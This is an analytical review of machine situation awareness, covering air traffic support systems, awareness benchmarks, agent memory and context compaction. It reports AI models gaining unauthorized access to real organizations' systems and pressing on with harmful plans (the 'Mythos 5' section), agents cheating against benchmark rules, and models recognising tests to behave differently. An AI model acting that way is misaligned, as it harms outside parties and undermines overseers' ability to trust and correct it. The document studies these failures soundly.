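*Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) points out that Endsley describes the three processes in the abstract and does not say how to implement them. An engineer told to make a machine "comprehend" still has to decide which meanings are possible and how the machine should choose between them. Testing a machine's SA is also difficult. According to *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (2025), most research on robot SA deals with one specific problem at a time, and there are few measures of a robot's SA as a whole.

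A machine that has SA is different from one that supports a person's SA. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) compares a mobile interface for people working alongside a robot with augmented reality, which overlays information on their view. It measures what the people know about the robot and their surroundings, and the robot itself might have very little SA. A driverless car, by contrast, could have excellent SA without giving its passengers any information.

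Each level takes computing time, and engineers have seldom checked whether the higher levels improve results enough to justify it. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026) tested this in software that ranks security alerts so that analysts can investigate the real attacks first. Information about how events had caused one another (Level 2) improved the ranking substantially. On one of the two datasets, adding a 40-minute projection (Level 3) moved the average attack-related alert from 22nd place to between 8th and 9th. But the benefit varied with how far ahead the software projected, and the researchers concluded that richer awareness does not necessarily improve the ranking.

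### A machine that watches air traffic

The European research project AISA, which ended in 2022, built an experimental system to share the monitoring of en route traffic with controllers. *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the three levels with two aircraft at the same altitude on crossing routes.

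*Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System* (Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues, 2022) describes a system whose parts correspond roughly to the three levels. The system takes each aircraft's position, speed and altitude from a simulator and stores them in a knowledge graph, a database that records how facts are related. A reasoning engine then applies rules based on controllers' expertise. For example, it compares an aircraft's altitude with the altitude the controller has cleared it to, and reports that the aircraft is descending towards its cleared level. Machine-learning modules predict where the aircraft will go and which will conflict. The system also keeps a copy of every past state of the traffic, including each aircraft's altitude.

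The project automated 46 of the 57 controller tasks it had chosen, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. Processing one traffic snapshot took about five seconds, similar to the time a controller's display takes to refresh. The conflict detection module was 70% accurate. How good that is depends on the test cases, because a program that always answered "no conflict" would be right much more often in ordinary traffic.

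To compare the machine with people, Samardžić and colleagues had controllers handle simulated traffic with unusual events. They looked for signs that a controller had lost track of something and checked whether the automated tasks would have caught it. The tasks caught every such lapse. This result is encouraging, but the researchers used only selected tasks and defined the signs of lost awareness themselves. The comparison is also better suited to finding things the controllers missed than things they understood and the machine did not.

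Tukarić and colleagues rated the machine separately on a six-level scale of machine awareness devised by Axel Jantsch and Kalle Tammemäe. The criteria include whether a system interprets its measurements robustly, keeps a history, and can assess how well it is meeting its goals. They placed AISA at the highest level, provided its partial protection against faulty data counts as robust. The rating is generous in places. AISA meets the requirement to adapt to reduce the gap between actual and desired values only because a human controller reads its output and acts. Ratings also depend more on which functions a system has than on how well they work, so a system with a 70% accurate conflict detector can reach the top level.

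AISA was meant to support controllers' SA as well as have its own. In the trials, controllers judged their own SA more critically when they knew about the machine's SA.

Its successor, AWARE, takes a more conventional approach to projection. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, describe a conflict detector that uses fixed calculations on predicted flight paths instead of machine learning. It looks 15 minutes ahead and reports a conflict if two aircraft will be closer than both the horizontal and the vertical minimum. To put both distances on one scale, it adds them as

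separation = horizontal distance + vertical distance × (5 miles / 1,000 feet).

The formula therefore treats a vertical gap of 500 feet as equal to a horizontal gap of 2.5 miles, because each is half the legal minimum in its direction. The actual length of 500 feet is only 0.08 miles. The formula is a simple form of comprehension because it converts a distance into what that distance means for the goal of keeping aircraft apart.

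The tool also proposes manoeuvres and checks each one with the detector. For example, it would reject slowing the second of the two crossing aircraft to 384 knots because the pair would still pass too close together. It tests each manoeuvre starting immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and calls it conflict-free only if all three versions are. The delays allow for the time a controller takes to read the proposal and a pilot takes to carry it out.

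Johannes Kepler University Linz's *AWARE* explains that the project also plans to compare the controller's SA with the machine's by tracking what the controller attends to. The assistant could then help with the controller's current task or take over a different one.

Other researchers want to use language models for such work. *Governing the Transition to Action* evaluates three designs for a simulated air traffic control environment against requirements that include a model of the current state and a record that people can audit. It concludes that only a multi-step agent connected to a knowledge graph can meet all the requirements.

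### Three meanings for language models

Researchers who write that a language model has "situational awareness" may mean any of three things. Some use the term in Endsley's sense, for knowledge of a changing task environment.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, use situation awareness to mean awareness of the "non-agent environment". They put a model's knowledge of itself under self-awareness, its monitoring of its own thinking under metacognition, and its understanding of people and other agents under social awareness. Endsley, by contrast, treats other people as part of the situation, since an air traffic controller must know what pilots have requested. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey that discusses agents with bodies, stays closer to Endsley by including other agents in the situation.

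In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Richard Ngo, Lukas Berglund, Rudolf Laine and their co-authors have used it this way. Under a definition quoted in the lecture slides *The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) for LLMs* (2025), a model is situationally aware if it is "aware that it's a model" and can recognize whether it is in testing or deployment. Safety researchers care about this because a model that can recognize a test might behave well only during tests.

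Here is how the three meanings would apply to a language model that assists an air traffic controller:

| Fact the assistant might know | Endsley | *AI Awareness* | Self-knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A storm will close the airport in ten minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A pilot is about to ask for a different altitude | Yes | No (social awareness) | No |
| The assistant is a language model | No (a fixed fact) | No (self-awareness) | Yes |
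| The traffic is simulated, to test the assistant | Yes, if it affects the task | Yes, in practice | Yes |

The meanings overlap in the last row. By its own definition, the *AI Awareness* taxonomy should probably treat being tested as a fact about the model, but its evaluation section counts it as situational awareness.

The meanings of "situational awareness" are easy to mix up. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines it as self-knowledge that a model can act on, then lists two tests of it. Laine's dataset of over 13,000 questions does test self-knowledge, but SA-Bench tests perception of an environment, comprehension of a situation and projection of the future. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

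### Five rungs and three levels

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, a position paper, rank situational awareness in five levels, which resemble Endsley's only in being numbered. Sahoo and colleagues do not make the comparison in the right-hand column:

| Level in *The Reasoning Trap* | What the system knows | Nearest equivalent in Endsley's theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Self-recognition | It is an AI or a language model | Static knowledge, which is not SA |
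| 2. Context recognition | Whether it is in a test or in real use | Comprehension |
| 3. Training awareness | How its training and rewards worked | A mental model |
| 4. Strategic awareness | How its outputs will affect its own future | Projection |
| 5. Self-modelling | How it will behave and where its reasoning fails | A mental model of itself, used for projection |

Endsley's levels rank how far someone has got in understanding any kind of situation. The five-level ladder ranks kinds of knowledge a system could have about itself, in an order meant to reflect increasing danger. A forecasting program could predict a storm perfectly without reaching any level of the ladder, and a model at the ladder's fourth level might be unable to work out when two aircraft will meet. The term "Level 2 situational awareness" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the scale.

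Sahoo and colleagues argue that better logical reasoning will push models up the ladder, because the rules of inference are the same whether the subject is chemistry or the model itself. They propose that awareness increases in proportion to

(1 + *D*)(1 + *I*)(1 + *A*) − 1,

where *D*, *I* and *A* are the improvements in deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). If all three improve by 10%, the result is 0.331, against 0.30 if one improves by 30% and the others stay the same. They conclude that balanced progress is disproportionately dangerous, but for small improvements the formula gives only a slight difference, and they have not fitted it to data.

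The broader argument is plausible but leaves out where the premises come from. Even a model with perfect logic can't infer that it is in a test without some evidence.

### What the benchmarks test

*Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models* (Tang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SA-Bench, which follows Endsley's levels most directly but predates every current model.

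*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more demanding benchmark, MM-SA-Bench, built from replays of a Chinese online wargame platform. In its 424 questions, people and models identify terrain and units, judge the units' relative positions, compare the strength of the two sides and assess the situation as a whole. The first two tasks are close to perception and the last is close to comprehension. None of the six categories is devoted to projection.

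| Participant | Overall | Terrain | Relations between units | Whole situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 79.9 | 72.1 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
| Doubao-v1 | 58.2 | 57.9 | 71.3 | 29.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 44.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 12.5 |
| GLM-4V | 27.0 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 26.4 | 45.4 | 14.7 | 8.3 |

Doubao-v1 came within 9 points of people on relations between units but was 57 points behind on questions about the whole situation. That resembles Endsley's novice, who perceives the elements but cannot put them together. The scores in the last column probably rest on very few questions, though. All four models' scores there are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that there were only 24 questions. If so, GLM-4V beat Doubao-v1 by nine correct answers to seven. The gap between people and models is too large to be chance, but these models are well over a year old, so it is weak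 evidence about current ones.

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 14,381 items. They used the taxonomy from *AI Awareness*, which some of them helped write. Situational awareness, one of the taxonomy's four kinds of awareness, has four tasks: working out causes from a text, recognizing misuse, planning, and judging whether a text comes from evaluation, deployment or another stage of a model's life. They score each kind of awareness out of 100 and average the four scores.

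The models' overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest. Thirty-six people also answered a subset of 153 questions. On this subset, the best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9, compared with 66.7 for engineers, 65.8 for PhD students and 62.7 for high-school students. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models surpass the human average, but a lead of 0.1 points over 12 engineers is effectively a tie. The comparison is also between the best of 18 models and an average person.

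The median model beat people only at judging the stage, the one situational task that tests self-knowledge. People have no reason to be good at this task. A model could therefore raise its "situational awareness" score by getting better at recognizing tests, without understanding anything else about its environment. Li and colleagues also report that better reasoning does not necessarily bring better awareness, which is in some tension with the argument of *The Reasoning Trap*.

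Neither MM-SA-Bench nor AwarenessBench tests whether a model can keep up with a changing situation. The wargame replays contain a lot of movement, but each question is about material from a game that has already finished. In the sample planning task from AwarenessBench, the model is given a description of coloured blocks and must produce a sequence of moves that would reach a goal. It has to predict the effects of its own moves, which is a kind of projection, but the blocks don't move while it plans.

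In a closer equivalent of SAGAT, researchers would send a model a stream of air traffic reports and stop at random points to ask which aircraft will conflict. Some of the earlier reports would be out of date by then.

### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

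Anthropic was most concerned about the model Claude Mythos 5. Its exercise began in a simulated environment, so its starting assumption was correct. The assumption became false when the model reached the internet, but the model kept writing that everything it met was simulated. Anthropic later showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% of them that way.

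In Endsley's terms, which Anthropic does not use, this looks like a Level 2 error caused by a wrong starting model. The information was available, and copies of the same model could interpret it correctly, so the problem was not perception. The model fitted each new fact into a picture that was no longer true, as air traffic controllers do when they explain away signs that they have misunderstood the traffic. (The two percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The copies had to answer the question for every output, whereas the original model raised it only when it chose to, and the copies had not read the instructions saying that the environment was simulated.)

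It was reasonable to trust those instructions at first, but not indefinitely. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that an environment is simulated, and each new cue is twice as likely on the real internet. After seven independent cues, the odds are 128 to 99 that it is real. Cues can shift the odds only if a simulation would look different from the real internet. Another model, an internal research model, tested whether its internet was real and decided that it was in a complete replica. Since a perfect replica would produce the same cues as the real internet, no cue could count against that belief.

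Anthropic also stopped copies of the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The procedure is much like a SAGAT freeze, except that the earlier text stays visible. Each question goes to a copy, so it cannot influence the original run, as a question to a human pilot could. Soon after the model committed to a harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real effect. That share fell to about 15% within a couple of hundred actions and later to almost none.

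But these answers may not show what the model had concluded. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as private, and 13% otherwise. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into text also gave weak signs that it sometimes registered its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated.

Mythos 5's actions are a bigger problem for the Level 2 reading. If a mistaken belief had caused the harm, correcting the belief should have prevented it. In replays from one point in the transcript, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet kept the model from carrying out the original plan. Endsley's separation of awareness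 from choice is useful here because Mythos 5 seems to have failed at both. Anthropic reached a similar view. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to the models' belief that their targets were simulated, but in September it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

The Level 2 reading fits the research model better. The model eventually recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. It always stopped if its reasoning began with a statement that the surroundings were real, and never if it began with a statement that they were simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack.

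Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Before doing so, the two newer models always stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test cannot show whether they would notice if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

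## Memory and situation awareness in artificial agents

Keeping up with a changing situation takes memory, and agents built on language models have several kinds. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes an agent as an application that does a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests. The model retains nothing between calls. In each call, it has only its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the text the application sends.

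Clay, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Cognitively Inspired Components for Social Conversational Agents*, proposed giving chatbots working, semantic and episodic memory modelled on people's. Many agents now have parts that roughly correspond to these:

| Part of the agent | Nearest human counterpart | What it might hold for an agent handling air traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context window | Working memory | Recent radar reports, messages and a half-finished calculation |
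| Trained weights | Semantic memory, schemas and mental models | The 5-mile rule and how fast a heavy jet can climb |
| Stored logs and notes | Episodic memory and external reminders | An instruction the agent gave a flight twenty minutes ago |
| Summary of a full context | The gist | "Five arrivals in one stream, one conflict resolved" |

### The context window and working memory

Working memory holds about four chunks, while the largest context windows now hold about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A controller's 21 facts about seven aircraft would take up a few hundred tokens. While text remains in the window, it doesn't fade as unrehearsed memories do, so an altitude that arrived an hour ago is still there, digit for digit.

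Models have also become much better at finding a particular item in a long text. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the retrieval test MRCR v2 with a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 96.3% for the new model and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. The two companies may not have run the test in the same way, but simple retrieval is no longer the main difficulty.

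Language models can find information in their context window more easily than they can use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) covered five models and four tasks, and found that longer inputs lowered performance even when a model could retrieve everything relevant and the researchers had removed all distractions.

A problem's position in a long text can also affect whether a language model solves it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either at the end of a long text or in the middle, surrounded by other problems with worked solutions. With 64,000 tokens of text, the model MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor's accuracy fell only from 100% to 68%, and that of three other newer models hardly fell. But when the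 surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 percentage points.

Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Apparently, the models often solved the wrong problem. A radar report that labels each aircraft should cause less such confusion.

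The effect of position also changes as the window fills. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that models neglected the middle until the input filled about half the window. Beyond that, material at the beginning lost its advantage, and models did best with material nearest the end. An agent with a nearly full window might therefore use the latest radar report well but neglect an instruction from the start of the shift. The effect also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was lowest in the middle for questions about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence, probably by matching superficial cues.

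The lack of fading can cause errors. In a test that Wang and Sun introduced in *Unable to Forget* (2025), a model reads a stream of labels and values, in which later values replace earlier ones, and then has to give the latest value for a label. *Learning to Forget* (2026) notes that models erred systematically by returning overwritten values. Psychologists call this proactive interference, and it also affects people.

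Air traffic produces this kind of stream. A flight that climbs through 30,000, 31,000 and 32,000 feet leaves three altitudes in the context window, two of them out of date. Forgetting helps a person tell which is current. Under the ACT-R formula with the usual decay rate, an altitude heard once has an activation of −0.80 after 5 seconds and −2.05 after 60 seconds, so the newer figure will usually come to mind first. In a context window all three are equally legible, and the model has to infer the current one from their order or time stamps.

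The context window is therefore more like a printout of the whole shift than a controller's working memory. The information in it doesn't fade, but the model may attend to the wrong part.

### Trained weights and long-term memory

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, points out that much of machine learning already deals with semantic memory (facts) and procedural memory (skills), though researchers seldom use those names. A model's weights hold both. They can also serve many of the functions of a schema or mental model by supplying default values and predictions for a traffic conflict the system has not encountered before.

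An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works. Expert air traffic controllers may be able to store a new altitude in long-term memory within seconds, as Ericsson and Kintsch proposed, but the agent can't store one in its weights. It has to keep today's altitudes in its context window or in a file.

An air traffic controller who is surprised by a go-around adds an exception to their mental model and may still remember it ten years later. An agent can take account of a surprise while the description of it remains in the context window, but in the next session it will make the original prediction again unless the exception was recorded or the model was retrained.

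### Logs, notes and episodic memory

DeChant uses a definition of episodic memory that some researchers apply to animals, in which it combines what happened, when and where. This is less demanding than the account of Endel Tulving, the psychologist who first distinguished episodic from semantic memory. He described recalling an event as conscious "mental time travel", which would seem to rule out software. Scrub jays meet the definition DeChant uses, since they behave as if they remember which food they hid, where, and when. A dated log of an agent's own actions would serve much the same function, if the agent can retrieve its entries.

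An agent's log is more faithful than human memory, which can change each time a person recalls an event, but the agent has to search the log to retrieve anything from it. An air traffic controller who sees a familiar call sign may suddenly remember that the pilot complained about turbulence. An agent would have to suspect that the log contained something relevant before it searched for the complaint.

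Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested whether a complete log helps. Whenever an agent's context reached a set limit, their software saved the whole history to disk and replaced it with a summary that included the file's location. On three benchmarks of long tasks, this worked no better than an ordinary summary. One model's score for reproducing research papers, that of GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

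A reminder gives an agent information without requiring it to search. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a second agent that keeps a record of requirements, previous attempts, the reasons they failed and unfinished subgoals. It reviews the main agent's recent steps at fixed intervals and decides whether to insert a reminder. The reminder works more like an alarm than a label on a display, because the main agent doesn't have to realize that it has forgotten something.

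OpenAI has taken another approach in Codex, its coding tool, where GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. The company introduced this because repeated summaries can lose information, such as why an attempted fix failed.

### Summaries and the gist

When the context window fills up, most agent software uses context compaction, usually by having the model summarize the history and continue from the summary. The controller who remembers five aircraft as one stream does something similar. But a cue may bring back details that a person seemed to have forgotten, while *Context Compaction Theory* stresses that whatever a compaction discards no longer reaches the model in that session.

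In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much summarizing an agent's history reduces its ability to finish a task. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped each one a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then summarized the history in about a tenth of its original length. The agent resumed from the same point with the original instructions and the summary, and could take only as many further actions as the original successful run had needed.

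The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. The test was severe because the coding histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, which no real agent would have needed to shorten, and an agent that needed one extra action counted as failing. The figures show how much a drastic summary can lose, not how often agents fail in normal use.

Some summaries left out critical information. In failed runs where this happened, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done than in other failed runs. Some summaries also presented a tentative idea as an established fact. This error appeared in 57% of the runs that ended early in failure, compared with 46% of those that ran out of actions. Endsley counts a person's confidence in information as part of their SA, but these summaries omitted the uncertainty. A controller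 would make a similar error by noting that a flight was "probably descending" and later remembering only that it was descending.

Summaries also lose some kinds of information more than others. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In a benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth about two, even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. Results differed greatly between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7.

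The agents' scores often barely dropped, because an agent can see what it is building by reading its own files. The rules, however, existed only in the context. Losing them does not explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first summary. For an air traffic agent, the equivalent of these rules would be a temporary restriction on part of the sector. Endsley and Rodgers count such restrictions as part of a controller's SA, and an agent that lost one could keep moving aircraft efficiently through closed airspace.

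### Does situation awareness require episodic memory?

DeChant argues that without episodic memory a model can have "only a very limited form of situational awareness". An agent can't know much about its situation if it doesn't know what it has done, what environments it has seen or which tasks it has completed. With such memories, it could learn about the people it deals with and the tasks it usually gets. It could also learn its own strengths and weaknesses, some of which it can discover only from its successes and failures.

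DeChant uses the term situation awareness more broadly than Endsley does, to mean a model's ability to connect its general knowledge with the details of its own circumstances. The conclusion is less obvious in Endsley's sense, but it is hard to dispute in DeChant's, since an agent's history is a large part of its circumstances.

An agent switched on while the two aircraft are on crossing routes, with no episodic memory of anything earlier, can reach all three levels of situation awareness if the display gives each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed.

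Now suppose the display doesn't show speed. One reading puts the first aircraft 40 miles from the crossing point, and another a minute later puts it at 32 miles. The agent can calculate that the aircraft is approaching at 8 miles a minute only if it still has the first reading.

The display also doesn't record what the agent itself has done. Suppose the agent has just told the second aircraft to slow down, but the pilot has not yet done so and the display still shows 432 knots. Without a record of the instruction, the agent would predict a collision course and might turn the first aircraft as well. Unfinished tasks, such as a promise to call a pilot back about a higher altitude, may not appear on the display at all.

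How much an agent needs to remember therefore depends on how much of the past its surroundings preserve. In the coding part of CompAct-Bench, Chen and colleagues compared agents that resumed with the files as they stood with agents that had the same number of actions left but had to start again from the original files:

| Point at which the task stopped | Original files, no history | Current files, no history | Current files and a summary |
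| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Half | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| Three-quarters | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

An agent with no history completed most of the tasks if it could see the current files. A summary helped at the two later stopping points, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it supplied information missing from the files, such as earlier decisions, rejected options and next steps. Web searches leave no files that show their progress, and even with a summary, agents completed 53% of search tasks interrupted a quarter of the way through and only 35% of those interrupted at three-quarters.

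*EMBER-Bench* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on situations in which the current view isn't enough to choose the next action. The researchers filmed household tasks from the point of view of the person doing them, then stopped the video and asked what the person should do next. Sometimes the person had made a mistake that still needed correcting, or someone else had moved an object. With only the current view, models chose the right action from four options 26.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Because the researchers had revised or removed questions that the current view could answer, this result shows that the current view is sometimes insufficient, but not that this is common.

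The models did better with video of what had happened earlier, but the best of 16 still answered only 61.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 98.3% for two people. The questions included some about which past event had made an action necessary. For some of the questions, six of the models also received a written log of completed actions, which raised their accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Adding notes on the causes and consequences of earlier events raised it by another 13 points. The models had lacked comprehension, Endsley's Level 2, more than they had lacked a record of completed actions.

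DeChant is therefore right that an agent needs some record for many tasks, but "very limited" is too strong as a general description of SA in Endsley's sense. The record can also be simple, since one earlier radar reading in the context window is enough to calculate a speed. DeChant doubts that long context windows will be enough in the end, because reprocessing an agent's whole history at every step is wasteful, some agents may run for decades, and long inputs can degrade performance.

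DeChant also cites evidence that people with damage to brain regions involved in memory imagine future events in less detail and less coherently. This suggests that episodic memory contributes to projection in people, but it doesn't show that an agent needs episodic memory to project. Predicting where two aircraft will meet takes arithmetic and knowledge of how aircraft fly, and an agent can learn both in training.

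### Four principles for safe memory

DeChant expects episodic memory to make agents more useful and, in some ways, easier to supervise, because people could check what an agent had done. But an agent could also use its memories to keep up a deception, or it could retain private information or draw the wrong lesson from an event. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner go to a neighbour's apartment to borrow sugar. When someone later asks it to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's apartment, having missed that the owner asked permission. An agent that remembers earlier safety tests might also learn to anticipate them and behave differently at other times.

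To reduce such risks, DeChant proposes four principles:

1. Users should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Memories should be in a format that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

The robot's owner could apply the second principle by deleting the memory of the sugar. The third principle is a reason not to store memories in a model's weights, because methods for removing information from weights are unreliable. A plain text log meets the first three principles fairly easily.

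The fourth is harder to reconcile with how agents work now. DeChant accepts that an agent has to shape a memory when forming it, but doesn't want the agent to change it afterwards. In repeated compaction, the model keeps rewriting its own earlier summaries, which is how the rules against cheating disappeared. Keeping the original history alongside the summary, where the agent can read but not change it, would come closer to what DeChant wants.

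Deleting memories can also harm situation awareness. If a user deletes a conversation with a pilot to protect privacy, the agent may lose the record that it has already cleared that pilot to descend.

### A freeze test for agents

Nobody appears to have published a version of SAGAT for AI agents that removes the view of the environment and then restores it, but such a test would be fairly simple to run.

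Suppose an agent is handling simulated air traffic. At a random moment, the experimenter stops the simulation and makes two copies of the agent, each with the same context and notes. One copy loses access to the radar and every other tool that reads the environment, while the other can still consult the radar, which shows the frozen traffic. Both answer the same questions at all three levels of situation awareness, including some about rates of change, the agent's earlier instructions and its unfinished tasks. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record.

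If the copy without radar answers 60% of the questions correctly and the copy with radar answers 85%, the agent needs the radar for the additional 25 percentage points. A third copy could have the radar but no history. If it scored 50%, memory would be adding 35 points to what the agent could learn from the radar alone. Chen et al. and Cai et al. have tested agents or models without their history, but they scored task completion and the choice of the next action rather than knowledge of the situation.

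Hiding the radar wouldn't remove old radar reports from the context window. The first copy would be like a pilot who faces a blank screen but still has a printout of every earlier reading. To see which store the answers came from, the experimenter could repeat the test just after a compaction, or without the notes. Some freezes should also come a minute or two after the agent last checked the radar, so that it has to update an old picture of the situation.

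Questions put to copies of an agent can't influence the original run, as in Anthropic's investigation of the Mythos 5 incident. Each question can also go to a fresh copy, so that one question doesn't give away the answer to another. A hundred answers from one freeze measure precisely what the agent knew at that moment but reveal little about the rest of the shift, so researchers still need to test the agent in other situations.

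A correct answer also shows only that the agent can work out a fact when asked, not that it was using the fact. In *EMBER-Bench*, models that correctly identified the past event behind an action were no more likely to choose that action when they had to decide for themselves (34% in both cases). The experimenter should therefore let the original run continue and check whether the agent acts on the facts its copies reported.
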